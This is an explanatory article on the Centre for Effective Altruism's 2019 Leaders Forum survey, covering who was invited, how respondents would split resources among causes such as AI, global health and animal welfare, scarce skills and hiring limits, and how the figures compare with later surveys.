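# The 2019 EA Leaders Forum and its survey of priorities

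## The meeting, the guest list and the questionnaire

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and carry out the ways of doing the most good with their money and time. From 2016 to 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran the EA Leaders Forum, an annual invitation-only meeting of some of the movement's more influential members. In mid-2019 CEA sent the invitees a questionnaire titled "Priorities for Effective Altruism", and in November it published the 33 responses on the EA Forum, the movement's main website for written discussion. Respondents to this Leaders survey gave their views on how to divide the movement's resources among causes, which skills were scarce, and what the movement was getting wrong.

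People around two young charities, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, set up the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2011 as an umbrella organisation. They chose its name by a vote, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*. Around 2016 CEA took on projects of its own, and by the start of 2019 it had 20 staff and about ten sizeable projects, including the Leaders Forum. *Mistakes we've made*, CEA's public list of its failings, attributes many of them to taking on too much and to having five chief executives or directors between 2016 and 2019. The last of the five, Max Dalton, was still interim director when the 2019 forum took place.

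80,000 Hours, which helped write the questionnaire, advises people on careers that do a lot of good. Open Philanthropy was the movement's largest grantmaker, and most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

People in the movement call the broad problems they might work on "cause areas". When CEA analysed the survey, it sorted these into three groups. Near-term work helps people or animals alive now or soon. CEA put global health, farm animal welfare and wild animal welfare in this group. Longtermist work aims to improve the long-run future, on the view that the people who may live in later centuries matter a great deal and could vastly outnumber those alive today. CEA counted artificial intelligence, pandemics, other extinction risks and broader efforts to improve the future as longtermist.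 Meta work means building the movement or researching which causes matter most. CEA acknowledged that the sorting is rough. Preventing a pandemic, for example, also helps people alive now.

### A meeting that shrank and changed its name

CEA invited about 100 people to the first Leaders Forum in 2016, and 62 came. That meeting had no particular theme. The next year CEA focused the forum on the movement's strategy, the health of its community and the dangers it faced, so it invited fewer people.

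80,000 Hours surveyed attendees at the next two meetings. For *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 38 people filled in a questionnaire, most of them at the forum in Oakland, California, that August. A side survey at the same event drew 22 answers, about 60% of those attending, which suggests about 37 people attended. The forum met in Oakland again in June 2018, and 37 people answered the survey for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

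In these earlier surveys, 80,000 Hours tried to hear from at least one person at every organisation that had full-time staff and founders who strongly identified with effective altruism. The forum was a convenient place to find such people, and 80,000 Hours emailed others to fill the gaps. In 2017, where necessary, it replaced people who did not answer with the next most senior person at the same organisation. In 2019, by contrast, CEA surveyed its own guest list, so the results depend much more on whom it invited.

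The 2019 meeting was the last to be called the EA Leaders Forum. Dalton had already told readers of the survey that the name was probably a mistake, though some of his colleagues worried that changing it would cause confusion. In 2020 the event moved online as the Virtual Coordination Forum. Dalton (2020) reported in *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* that it had 30 attendees and two topics, the movement's relationship to longtermism and the audience the movement should try to reach.

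The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later wrote that it had changed the event's name because, over time, it had invited people disproportionately from organisations with a longtermist outlook or a focus on global catastrophic risks. It said it should have dropped the old name once the guests were no longer a representative group of leaders. The new name was meant to go with a more modest description of the event, as a place to build relationships and stimulate discussion "rather than making decisions for the community". The EA Forum wiki entry *Meta Coordination Forum* cites CEA's page for nearly the opposite point, that the new name emphasised "coordination and decision-making". CEA's own wording is the better guide to what it meant.

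The event has been called the Meta Coordination Forum since 2022. The word "Meta" suits the more recent guests. According to *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024), 39 people who led community-building organisations and projects met near Santa Cruz, California, in 2024.

### How CEA chose the guests in 2019

Amy Labenz, who ran the event for CEA, drew up a longlist of possible guests and asked some advisers outside CEA for suggestions. She, Dalton and their colleague Julia Wise then voted "yes", "no" or "maybe" on each person, often adding comments. Labenz made the final decisions based on those votes. Dalton later said that the guest list probably leaned towards people the three of them knew.

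The initial list had 58 names. CEA emailed the questionnaire to 56 people around 1 July and has not explained the difference. Thirty-three people answered. *CEA's 2019 Annual Review* reports that around 40 people came to the meeting. Some of the 33 did not attend, and not everyone who attended had filled in the questionnaire, so the survey is best understood as one of invitees.

The 59% response rate was lower than in 80,000 Hours' surveys, which got 86% in 2017 and about two-thirds in 2018. When CEA surveyed invitees to the 2023 forum, 41 of 45 replied. The 23 people who did not answer in 2019 may well have differed from those who did. Aaron Gertler, the CEA employee who wrote up the results, said the range of organisations would have looked more diverse if everyone had responded.

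Explaining what CEA looked for in a guest, Gertler first said that the event focused on "movement building and coordination". He said CEA preferred people who helped to shape the movement's overall direction, whatever cause they favoured, to people who mostly did research within one cause. His example was the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bed nets and receives donations from many people in the movement. Gertler knew of nobody on its staff who combined a strong interest in the movement with experience of building it, and he doubted that its chief executive would get much from most of the sessions.

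Some readers took "movement building" to mean recruitment, and pointed to recruiting organisations that seemed to be missing. Gertler then checked with Labenz and corrected himself, having slightly misread an internal document of hers. The forum's purpose was to discuss the movement's goals, health and trajectory, so "how much should we prioritise growth?" was a question for it and "how should we introduce newcomers to these ideas?" was not. The correction makes the guest list easier to understand, but it also leaves CEA with a vaguer criterion, because CEA had to use its own judgement about who shapes the movement's direction, whereas anyone can look up which organisations recruit people.

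### Who answered

CEA published a table of the number of respondents from each organisation, without their names. The respondents included both leaders and other staff, so an organisation may appear in the table even if its head did not take part.

| Organisation | Respondents | What it did in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 6 | Made grants across near-term, longtermist and meta work |
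| Future of Humanity Institute | 4 | Studied extinction risks and the long-run future, at Oxford |
| 80,000 Hours | 3 | Gave career advice |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 3 | Ran conferences, the EA Forum and support for local groups |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | 2 | Worked mainly on preventing large-scale future suffering |
| Global Priorities Institute | 2 | Did academic research on which causes matter most, at Oxford |
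| Animal Charity Evaluators | 1 | Assessed and recommended animal charities |
| Center for Applied Rationality | 1 | Taught workshops on reasoning |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 1 | Studied extinction risks, at Cambridge |
| DeepMind | 1 | Developed AI, as a company under Google's parent |
| Effective Giving | 1 | Advised large donors |
| Good Food Institute | 1 | Promoted alternatives to meat from farmed animals |
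| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 1 | Did research on AI safety |
| Small organisations, not named | 3 | Withheld, to protect the respondents' anonymity |
| No EA organisation | 3 | Large donors to such organisations, or advisers to them |

Six of the 33 respondents worked for CEA or 80,000 Hours, the two organisations that compiled the questionnaire. Together with Open Philanthropy, they employed more than a third of the respondents. GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, had respondents in both 2017 and 2018 but is not among the organisations named in 2019. The same is true of Rethink Charity, whose projects included research on the movement.

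The table omits some overlaps, since CEA listed each person under a single organisation even if they also worked for, advised or sat on the board of another. It is also a poor guide to the causes people worked on. 80,000 Hours had tried to sort its 2018 respondents by area of work, counting ten on the long-term future, eight on meta research, seven on movement building, four on animal welfare, two on poverty and five on something else. Gertler declined a reader's request for a similar breakdown of the 2019 group, saying that many respondents worked in several areas and that any figures he produced would be fairly subjective.

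CEA never released the full list of invited organisations. Gertler was ready to answer a reader's questions about nine organisations until one of them asked him not to. Answering for the other eight would have identified that one, so he didn't answer for any of them. He explained that some organisations do most of their work outside the movement and prefer not to be publicly connected with it.

### The questions and their limits

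In the first question, respondents chose up to six types of talent that their own organisation would need more of over the next five years, and did the same for the movement as a whole. CEA reused this question from the 2018 survey to compare the two years.

CEA then asked what rough percentage of the movement's resources should go to each cause area on a list over the next five years. "Resources" meant some fraction of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible gifts from other large donors, and the labour and influence of the roughly 1,000 most engaged people. CEA did not specify the fraction or how to weigh money against labour and influence. In a follow-up question about "Cause X", the movement's nickname for a hugely important problem that it has so far overlooked, respondents estimated the probability that some cause deserved over 20% of resources but was receiving little attention.

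Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how much shortages of money and of suitable people each held their organisation back, and could describe other constraints in their own words. They then chose the most pressing bottlenecks in what CEA thought of as a funnel, from first hearing of effective altruism, through growing interest and moderate commitment, to full dedication. In the last part, they could choose up to three of the movement's problems from a list, then write about the most pressing problem, what personally bothered them about the community, and which present mistakes they might regret in five years.

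Gertler acknowledged the survey's weaknesses. Many respondents had probably answered quickly, and readers cannot tell which figures are gut reactions and which come from years of thought. (80,000 Hours had given a similar warning about its surveys in 2017 and 2018.) Not everyone answered every question. The questions with numbers or fixed options drew 30 answers on average, and the one about Cause X drew 25. In a group that small, one person can noticeably affect the results. If one person out of 30 moves 30 percentage points from one cause to another, the group's average for each of those causes changes by one percentage point.

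Some of the wording was also ambiguous. Gertler thought respondents were most likely to have misunderstood the bottleneck question, because CEA had not told them that each option represented a stage in the funnel. One option referred to reaching more people "of the right kind" without defining the phrase. CEA published all the written answers except those of two participants who asked it not to.

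He described the results as a snapshot of a small, experienced group in July 2019. His firmest warning was against taking them as the view of the movement, of every organisation's leaders, or even of the thousand most involved people. For something closer to the movement's view, he pointed to the EA Survey, a separate questionnaire open to anyone in the movement, which had drawn thousands of responses in 2018. Readers soon discussed whether a warning inside the post was enough when its title included the words "EA Leaders Forum".

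### What is known of the meeting

Almost all the answers came in before the meeting began, so discussions there had little influence on them. Gertler reported that many sessions and conversations grew out of the survey and dealt with ways to strengthen the movement. He was on site but attended few sessions, and his impression was that the guests were generally optimistic about the movement's future, more so than a set of answers about problems would suggest. Dalton reported a year later that 93% of those who gave feedback called the event a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done.

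The best-documented session is a workshop called "Solutions in EA". Participants suggested how they, their organisations or the wider community could respond to the problems under discussion, and voted on one another's ideas. Four of the most popular were these:

- Notice when people have done something worth appreciating, and tell them so.
- Publish profiles of people doing valuable work outside AI and biosecurity, for instance at the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for better voting methods.
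- Say more often how admirable it is that people with ordinary jobs give 10% of their income to effective charities.
- Attach much heavier caveats to the movement's intellectual frameworks and advice, and put more emphasis on general principles.

A reader fairly called these vague and aspirational. Gertler replied that they were excerpts from notes of a longer discussion, and that several guests had named related plans in a feedback form at the end. He kept those plans private because the guests had not expected CEA to share them. An 80,000 Hours adviser who had attended said she now took more care to thank the people she advised. She had also recorded a podcast episode in which she mentioned her coming maternity leave, partly to counter the idea that effective altruism has to take over a person's life.

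The forum does not appear to have issued instructions to the movement. CEA staff said that, as far as they knew, nobody had used it to make broad decisions about effective altruism, and that guests typically swapped updates, identified problems and asked for advice. One sceptic replied that organisations were unlikely to send people to a meeting that had no effect on what they did afterwards. Both claims can be true, because guests could influence the movement without voting on anything. Several worked for its largest funder, and others ran its conferences or advised its members on their careers.

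## How the leaders would divide money and people among causes

The central question of the Leaders survey was how the movement should divide its money and the efforts of its roughly 1,000 most engaged members among causes over the next five years. On average, respondents gave 54.3% of these resources to longtermist work, 23.5% to near-term work and 20.3% to meta work. Almost all respondents gave something to each.

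The remaining 1.9% went to causes that respondents added themselves. One respondent wanted 15% for exploring other causes, 7% for economic development as distinct from health, and 3% for mental health. Another wanted 7% for near-term work such as scientific research and 7% for longtermist problems other than global catastrophes. Individual requests of this size had little effect on the average, which covered about 30 answers.

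### The causes one by one

Artificial intelligence came first by a wide margin. Its lead was a little harder to see because CEA had split AI into two options, one for work that assumes advanced AI will arrive relatively soon ("shorter timelines") and one for work that assumes it will take longer. Readers who discussed the results on the EA Forum cited 18% for the first option, about 30% for the two together, and 9% for biosecurity. That leaves roughly 15% for the other two longtermist options (other extinction risks and broad efforts to improve the long-run future).

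*Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares its results with those of 2019 and gives some of the remaining 2019 averages. Global health received 10.9%, farm animal welfare 9.5%, and research into which causes matter most 9.4%. The last figure implies about 11% for building the movement, the other part of meta work. Wild animal welfare received 3.5%, so AI received more than all the near-term causes combined.

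The three near-term figures add up to 23.9%, slightly more than CEA's 23.5%. Rethink Priorities probably left out the causes that respondents added themselves and scaled the rest up to 100%, which would produce almost exactly this difference.

Gertler told readers that he wouldn't rely much on any of these numbers, and thought they were useful mainly for ruling out extremes. For example, the median for wild animal welfare was above zero, whereas a median of zero would have meant that most respondents thought the cause didn't matter at all. The survey also let CEA check the common belief that the movement's leaders cared only about longtermism. Respondents gave near-term work nearly a quarter on average, which counts against that belief, at least for this group.

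### The cause nobody has found yet

In the "Cause X" question, leaders estimated the chance that some neglected cause deserved over 20% of resources. The 25 usable answers had a mean of 42.6% and a median of 36.5%. A quarter of them were 20% or lower, and a quarter were 70% or higher.

The comments show that respondents interpreted the question differently. One gave a 5% chance that such a cause existed and a 2% chance that the movement would find it within five years. Another said 10%, mostly because they doubted anyone could ever be sure enough about a new cause to commit a fifth of all resources to it. A third would have said nearly 100% if narrow bets on a particular technology counted, but settled on 70% for things people could reasonably foresee. A fourth expected the movement to discover new fields inside its existing causes (over 70%) but not another cause as large as the top few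 (under 25%). CEA left this answer out because it could not turn it into one number. One person objected to the name "Cause X" and refused to answer.

Gertler later decided that 20% had probably been too high a threshold, since no option on the main list had averaged 20% and a Cause X would have had to outrank them all. That was true only because CEA's list split AI into two options. Together they totaled about 30%, so a new cause at 20% would have come second.

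CEA repeated the question before the 2023 forum and kept the 20% threshold. The 31 people who answered gave a mean of 26% and a median of 10%. Three declined because they found the terms too poorly defined. The most popular candidate, with three mentions, was digital sentience, the possibility that computer systems could have experiences that matter morally.

### What an average of ideals can mean

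One reader converted the percentages into numbers of people. Giving wild animal welfare 3.5% of resources would mean 35 of the 1,000 most engaged members, plus the money to support them. The main organisation in the field, Wild Animal Initiative, then had eight staff, most of them part-time. Growing from eight to 35 would take a lot of investment and management, and if 35 was meant as an average over the five years, the field would need more than 35 people by the end. The same calculation gives 90 people for biosecurity and 180 for AI on shorter timelines. The reader suspected that respondents had either ignored the practical problem of reaching these numbers or had meant only to rank the causes.

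The figure of 1,000 is uncertain. Another reader guessed that only 100 to 200 people were doing direct work in the movement. Gertler replied that the staff of four organisations (CEA, 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy and GiveWell) would be enough to reach 100, and that counting all employees of the charities GiveWell supports would bring the total to 1,000. A respondent could have had any of these groups in mind.

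A harder problem is that people can have different reasons for dividing resources among causes. Someone who is sure that AI matters most might still give 10% to global health because extra money for AI would achieve less and less, or because a broader movement attracts more people. Others might hedge against being wrong, or strike a bargain with members who have different values. A reader who listed such reasons pointed out that each leads to a different portfolio, and said he didn't know what the average of them meant. Todd, of 80,000 Hours, suggested in *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community* (2020) that some leaders may have thought the portfolio should represent the movement's views rather than their own.

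An average allocation can also be one that no respondent chose. If half the respondents wanted 50% for AI and the other half 10%, the average would be 30%. The 2019 figures summarize where the group leaned, but they are probably a poor guide to how many people any field should hire.

### The ideal and the actual

Before sending out the survey, CEA had not estimated how the movement was dividing its resources, so respondents had no agreed starting point. Todd later published an estimate in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). He called his figures extremely rough and had not checked them with the organisations and donors involved.

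For money, he averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, which came to about $260 million a year. He added about $100 million that other donors gave on GiveWell's recommendation, then mostly guessed how much smaller donors gave. His total for 2019 was $416 million. He left out anyone who did not give explicitly in the name of effective altruism, including the Gates Foundation, because otherwise he might have had to count billions of dollars of ordinary global health spending.

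Todd estimated how people were divided among causes from the 2019 EA Survey, in which members reported how engaged they were and which problems they worked on. He then combined the estimates for money and people by valuing each person's labour at $100,000 a year, a figure he said could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table compares his estimates with the leaders' averages.

| Cause | Share of funding | Share of the most engaged people | Combined | Leaders' ideal, 2019 |
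|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 44% | 6% | 30% | 11% |
| AI | 10% | 18% | 13% | about 30% |
| Meta work | 6% | 37% | 18% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% | 8% | 9% |

In three of the five rows, the leaders' ideal share is within about two percentage points of Todd's estimate of the actual share. Most of the difference is in global health and AI. By his estimate, global health got nearly three times the share the leaders wanted, and AI got less than half.

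Todd concluded that it wasn't fair to describe the movement as dominated by AI. He thought global health received so much partly because GiveWell attracted donors who would not fund anything else, and partly because people in the field were ready to spend money while those in other causes were still working out what to support. He hoped the other causes would grow without global health shrinking. But he advised people who were unsure whether to work on global health or an under-resourced cause to choose the under-resourced one. He stressed that personal fit and other considerations should count for much more than the portfolio.

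When 80,000 Hours posted the estimate on the EA Forum, one reader questioned whether the mismatch was a problem. The reader argued that global health already has a huge workforce outside the movement, so another committed member adds little there, while a donation can be used straight away. Far fewer outsiders were working on AI risk in the way the movement thought best, so its own people were harder to replace. Todd agreed that this was a factor. If this argument is right, money and people should go to different causes, and combining them into one percentage hides a sensible division of labour.

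A reader who came across the post in 2024 questioned whether the leaders' answers should be used as a target. He thought the movement's donations might be better evidence of what its members valued, and found it odd that Todd had not asked why the donations differed so much from the leaders' answers.

### How much depends on the price of labour

The combined figures are sensitive to the $100,000 value Todd put on labour. One reader argued for something closer to $400,000, saying that the movement was short of talent and that some people doing direct work could have earned millions elsewhere. At $400,000, labour makes up 69% of all resources instead of 36%. AI's share rises from 13% to about 16%, and global health's falls from 30% to about 18%. Meta work rises to 28%, from slightly below the leaders' ideal to well above it.

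The gap on AI remains whatever a year of labour is worth, because AI's combined share is a weighted average of its 10% share of the money and its 18% share of the people, and so cannot exceed 18%. The gap on global health is less secure, because it would close completely if a year of labour were worth about $1.1 million. That is a very high value, though Todd's factor of ten nearly reaches it. He preferred to look at money and people separately for this reason.

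Some of the headcounts are unreliable too. Another reader noted that many of those who said they worked on meta causes were volunteers running local groups in their spare time. Halving the estimate of their labour would cut meta work from 18% to about 12%, which Todd thought was a reasonable adjustment. Animal welfare work, by contrast, is probably undercounted. A reader who knew the field guessed that under 10% of employees at several of the larger animal charities funded by Open Philanthropy engaged with the movement's other ideas, and that far fewer filled in the EA Survey.

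Todd made one outright mistake, which he corrected in October 2021. He had written that about 2,300 people were at the highest level of engagement, 5 out of 5, but that was his estimate for levels 4 and 5 together. The table still describes the combined group, because he had checked that people at level 4 worked on much the same causes, but it doesn't describe level 5 alone. Todd estimated in 2020 that around 1,000 people were at level 5. If only their labour is counted, at $100,000 each, AI's combined share drops to about 11% and global health's rises to about 37%.

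### The same question at later meetings

CEA never officially released the results of the 2020 survey, but 80,000 Hours published a summary. Respondents wanted 28% for AI, 23% for meta work, 9% each for global health and biosecurity, and 8% for animal welfare. Todd found this split very similar to 2019's, though he noted that a higher share of the guests worked at longtermist organisations.

The 2020 survey asked separately about broad longtermist work, such as improving how institutions make decisions. The average answer was 9%. Todd estimated actual spending at 1%, which he called generous. He knew of no donor in the movement who gave more than $1 million a year to such work, and thought fewer than 100 people were doing it. The shortfall was proportionally much larger than the one for AI.

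AI's share rose from about 30% in 2019 to 46.6% in 2023, but changes to the survey's categories could account for nearly half of the increase. In 2023, CEA asked what the movement's work should be "in service of" and covered meta work in a separate question, where it received about 32%. Recruiting AI safety researchers would have counted as meta work in 2019, but could count as reducing the risk from AI in 2023. Excluding meta work from the 2019 answers raises AI's share that year to about 38%.

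The guests had also changed, and their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.6 percentage points for AI. CEA advised readers not to give the answers much weight, since it did not consider the group experts in allocating resources. Two respondents commented that money and people should be divided differently from each other, and one of them expected the difference to be large.

By 2024 AI's share was back to 26.8% in a survey of 25 people, which Rethink Priorities ran with CEA and 80,000 Hours. Global health got 15.7% and farm animal welfare 14.7%, both well above their 2019 levels. On a separate question about broad areas, respondents gave 45.2% to longtermist causes and 46.4% to near-term ones, with the near-term share split almost evenly between animals and people.

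| Cause | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | about 30% | 28% | 46.6% | 26.8% |
| Global health (2023: all near-term work for people) | 10.9% | 9% | 13.8% | 15.7% |
| Farm animals (2020: animal welfare; 2023: all near-term work for animals) | 9.5% | 8% | 12.1% | 14.7% |
| Biosecurity | 9% | 9% | 12% | 8.2% |

The apparent turn towards near-term causes in the last column may partly reflect changes in who was surveyed and what they were asked. CEA chose the 2024 attendees with a particular focus on decisions about funding and the movement's public image. In the detailed 2024 question, Rethink Priorities asked how to divide "financial resources", whereas the 2019 question had covered money and people together. Todd estimated that global health took 44% of the movement's money but only 6% of its most engaged people, so a respondent with the same views in both years might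 have given global health more in 2024.

The 2024 results also contain two sets of figures. In Rethink Priorities' comparison with 2019, global health is at 16.2% instead of 15.7%, and farm animal welfare is at 15.2% instead of 14.7%. Both are higher by the same proportion, about 3%. Rethink Priorities most likely dropped the categories that the two surveys did not share and scaled up the rest, much as it seems to have done with the 2019 figures. The difference is tiny compared with the range of respondents' answers, which ran from about 5% to 45% for AI and from about 5% to 40% for global health.

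The leaders had 30 minutes at the event to complete the whole survey, and two of them later wrote that they had felt rushed. Their ideal was still far from what Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, was doing. One reader of the Rethink Priorities post estimated that 46.6% of the money Open Philanthropy granted in 2024 went to global health, broadly defined, and 17.8% to its main programme on AI risk.

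## Scarce skills, hiring limits and complaints about the movement

Organisations would need people with the right skills to put any of these allocations into practice. In the movement, a "talent gap" is a skill that organisations need more of and find hard to hire for. The term spread after 80,000 Hours published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). At the time, many members were "earning to give", or taking well-paid jobs to donate much of the income. 80,000 Hours wanted those who could fill the gaps to consider working in those roles instead.

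The phrase "talent constrained" sometimes had a precise meaning, which was that someone who could take a reasonably important job at an organisation would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. Many readers understood it much more broadly. According to *The career and the community* (2019), the phrase misled many talented people, particularly recent graduates with few professional skills, who then couldn't find jobs in the movement and became disillusioned.

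In April 2019, about three months before the Leaders survey, 80,000 Hours added a warning to the 2015 article and to the write-ups of its 2017 and 2018 surveys. It explained that the term had caused confusion and that naming the specific skills holding back work on a particular problem was much more useful. It referred readers to *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, its November 2018 list of nine misconceptions. One was that any talented person could fill a talent gap. But organisations usually have a gap because they need an unusual combination of skills, so a gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help. In AI, for example, 80,000 Hours wanted machine learning researchers who understood safety, policy experts who could work in influential government jobs, and people able to run small non-profits.

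### The skills leaders picked

CEA asked about "types of talent" in 2019 because it was reusing the 2018 question. Respondents could pick up to six types for their own organisation and up to six for the movement. In *EA Leaders Forum*, Gertler (2019) found continued high demand for management, research, government and policy expertise, and the ability to work out what matters most.

Rethink Charity, which ran the EA Survey, published some of the percentages. For the movement as a whole, government and policy received 12.9% of the picks and management 12.3%, or about 22 and 21 people. For their own organisations, leaders most often picked generalist researchers (9.4%), operations (8.9%) and management (7.8%). Operations is the work that keeps an organisation running, such as finance, hiring and events.

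Around 12 people, or about 7%, chose the combined option of machine learning and technical AI expertise on each question. That is a modest result for a group that wanted to give AI about 30% of the movement's resources. In 2018, 19 people had picked it for the movement. But organisations working on AI also need managers, policy experts and operations staff, so demand for those skills partly reflects demand for AI work.

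To compare the two years, Gertler adjusted the 2018 figures twice. He first multiplied them by 33/38, because he counted 38 respondents in 2018 and 33 in 2019. The 2018 picks then added up to 308, compared with 351 in 2019, so he multiplied them by 351/308. Together, the two steps lowered the 2018 figures by about 1%. 80,000 Hours reported 37 respondents in 2018, but the discrepancy hardly matters because the second step makes the totals match regardless of the first.

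The table shows the largest changes, adding together the picks for respondents' own organisations and for the movement.

| Skill | Picks in 2018, before adjustment | Change in 2019, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Economists and other quantitative social scientists | 14 | +8 |
| One-on-one social skills and emotional intelligence | 17 | +8 |
| Working out what matters most | 25 | +6 |
| Movement building, including public speaking | 13 | +6 |
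| Operations | 41 | −16 |
| Other maths and statistics experts | 11 | −6 |
| Administrators and assistants | 14 | −5 |
| Web development | 6 | −5 |

Most of these changes are too small to mean much. A person could pick the same skill on both questions, so four people could account for a rise of eight, and three for a rise of six. With more than 20 skills on the list, a few would probably have moved this far by chance. The respondents also changed. Open Philanthropy had six in 2019, up from four in 2018, and the Future of Humanity Institute had four, up from two.

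The fall in picks for operations is harder to dismiss, because it must reflect the choices of at least eight people. Operations still ranked sixth. Gertler suggested that the movement might have begun to close the gap, but he noted that more people wanted operations staff for their own organisation than for the movement as a whole. Perhaps they overestimated how well other organisations were doing. Over a longer period, 2018 looks like the exception, since operations received 23 picks in the 2017 survey by 80,000 Hours, 41 in 2018 and about 25 in 2019.

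The question also didn't measure how much each skill was needed. One reader pointed out that the need for management might always be 10 out of 10 and the need for government expertise 7, yet both would make everyone's top six. He proposed rating each skill from 0 to 10, and asking separately how much the need for it would grow.

### Short of people, and short of people to manage them

On the survey's 1-to-5 scale for shortages, a 5 for money meant the organisation was considering shrinking to avoid running out. A 5 for people meant the organisation could not get any of the people it needed to grow, or was losing good staff.

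In 2018, organisations had rated themselves 1.5 for money and 2.8 for people on a scale from 0 to 4. Gertler added a point to each rating to match the new scale, giving 2.5 and 3.8, and found that views had changed very little since. He thought established organisations might be finding money and staff about as fast as they needed them, but expected newer and smaller ones to be in a different position.

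In written answers about what else constrained them, respondents most often named management and the capacity to train new staff. One said their organisation would hire more researchers if it could supervise them better. Another said that learning to do new kinds of work, and training people for it, was a much bigger bottleneck than finding good candidates. Others mentioned university bureaucracy, a wish to preserve their organisation's culture, and a hiring freeze while there was no permanent chief executive.

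Respondents raised similar concerns in their comments on bottlenecks in the movement's "funnel". One was tempted to choose reaching the right people as the main bottleneck, but wanted to fix the later stages first. Another thought that poor communication and a lack of management capacity put off many people who shared the movement's values. A third suspected that the movement's fields had become so specialised that newcomers were too intimidated to try to become experts.

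### Why qualified people still couldn't get jobs

In the 2019 EA Survey, 38% of the 1,206 members who answered a question on skills had at least three years of work experience or graduate study in one or more of the areas leaders most wanted. But of the 1,756 members who answered a question about what kept them from getting more involved, 29% said there were too few jobs that seemed a good fit, and 23% said it was too hard to get a job at an EA organisation.

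A reader of the 2018 results had already called it a paradox that organisations needed talent but many members couldn't get hired. This was partly because the survey's categories were much broader than any actual job. Three years of managing people in a large company would count as management experience, but might not prepare someone to lead a small research team. Rethink Charity found that 18% of members had management experience and 10% had experience in government or policy, but only 13 people, or 1%, had any in technical AI safety. Software engineering was the most common skill, at 27%, but leaders had shown little interest in it in 2018.

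Rethink Charity counted 607 members who had never worked at an EA organisation but had applied to one or planned to work at one. That was about three times the number of respondents who worked at one at the time (207). Half of the respondents who named a career path gave only one, which Rethink Charity thought might have added to the disillusionment over rejections.

80,000 Hours had made a similar calculation for a single job. A typical application process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, so an organisation so keen to hire that it tripled its acceptance rate would still turn down at least 70%. Higher pay helps less than one might expect, because existing staff may need raises too. If an organisation with ten equally paid employees has to raise everyone's salary by 10% to attract one more, the new person effectively costs about twice the old salary.

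The shortage of managers connects the two surveys. An organisation can have plenty of useful work and capable applicants, but more applicants won't help if nobody has time to train them. Todd reached a similar view in 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020), where he named organisational capacity, infrastructure and management as main bottlenecks, along with specialists who could start work straight away. Many applicants probably had better prospects elsewhere. 80,000 Hours stressed that universities, governments and companies could take on far more people than the movement's own non-profits.

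### What leaders disliked and feared

Many respondents who wrote about the movement's problems described it as closed and overconfident. One called it young, white, male, elitist and socially awkward, and thought this drove away people who could have contributed. Others mentioned groupthink or said outside experts saw the movement as insular. One regretted its failure to reach people in China, India, and the Arab and Spanish-speaking worlds.

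Gertler sorted the answers about what personally bothered people into four themes: arrogance, rude or awkward behaviour, poor professional standards or work-life balance, and overly prominent weird ideas. Most answers touched on at least one. Several respondents disliked how people behaved online, and one couldn't take interested friends to events because the other guests alienated them. Respondents agreed less about how demanding the movement should be. One complained that members were "too quick to settle for 'pretty good'". Another thought that the norm of ruthlessly maximising one's impact led to burnout and excluded people, especially women who wanted children.

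Asked what mistakes the movement might later regret, respondents most often wanted it to be more welcoming and more open to different views. The second most common theme was a wish for higher standards in research and strategy. Some respondents worried about restricting growth to an inner circle or relying too much on one-on-one conversations, while another worried about careless outreach in politically risky countries. Others feared a public scandal, a focus on too few careers, or having nothing to offer people without elite credentials.

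Several people thought AI was getting too much attention. One said that this led to overfunding and frustrated people who struggled to find a way to contribute. Another feared that the movement was betting too heavily on AI, which they thought would probably turn out to be "a damp squib". That prediction proved wrong. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

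### Too weird and too centralised

One reader noticed that leaders seemed to find the movement both too weird and too centralised, and asked whether the same people held both views. Gertler replied that most had raised only one of these concerns, though a few had raised both. He then tried to combine the two into one position, but warned that no single guest would have accepted all of it. He wrote that much of the new work outside the largest organisations dealt with very speculative causes and was less rigorous than the work of a group like GiveWell. On established causes, people were content to follow the big organisations' recommendations and did little to advance the causes further. In this combined view, leaders wanted more independent work on familiar problems.

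According to Gertler, some respondents who complained of "weirdness" worried that strange ideas might put off newcomers, some that they might harm the movement's reputation, and some that they might take up time members could spend on something more practical. The guests he heard were mostly concerned with publicity. They didn't mind people studying psychedelics, for instance, as long as newcomers didn't first hear of effective altruism as a group doing speculative research with no obvious public benefit.

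The reader wasn't fully persuaded, and thought people outside the main organisations might be especially well placed to take a quick look at speculative causes because they were less likely to share the organisations' blind spots. Leaders had put the chance of a major overlooked cause at over 40% on average. The reader also suggested that leaders might agree on the ideal balance of action and talk and disagree only about where the movement currently stood, so some would call for more action and others for more talk. Gertler thought this had probably affected the answers too.

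### Which skills came first in later surveys

In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked forum attendees to rate from 1 to 7 how valuable it would be to recruit for each skill. Leadership and strategy came first with an average of 6.8. Management, government and policy expertise, and media experience were also rated highly, while many technical skills got lower ratings. Philosophical training came last with 3.0. Philosophers had also come last in 2018, which 80,000 Hours attributed to a glut of philosophy graduates in the movement.

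The 2024 survey also helps to explain why organisations that want staff reject so many applicants. The median respondent valued hiring their second-choice candidate for a junior post at $95,000 more than leaving it empty, which Rethink Priorities thought might be close to the cost of hiring them. Many organisations might therefore do better to leave the post empty if their first choice declined. However, respondents found these questions difficult, and their estimates typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

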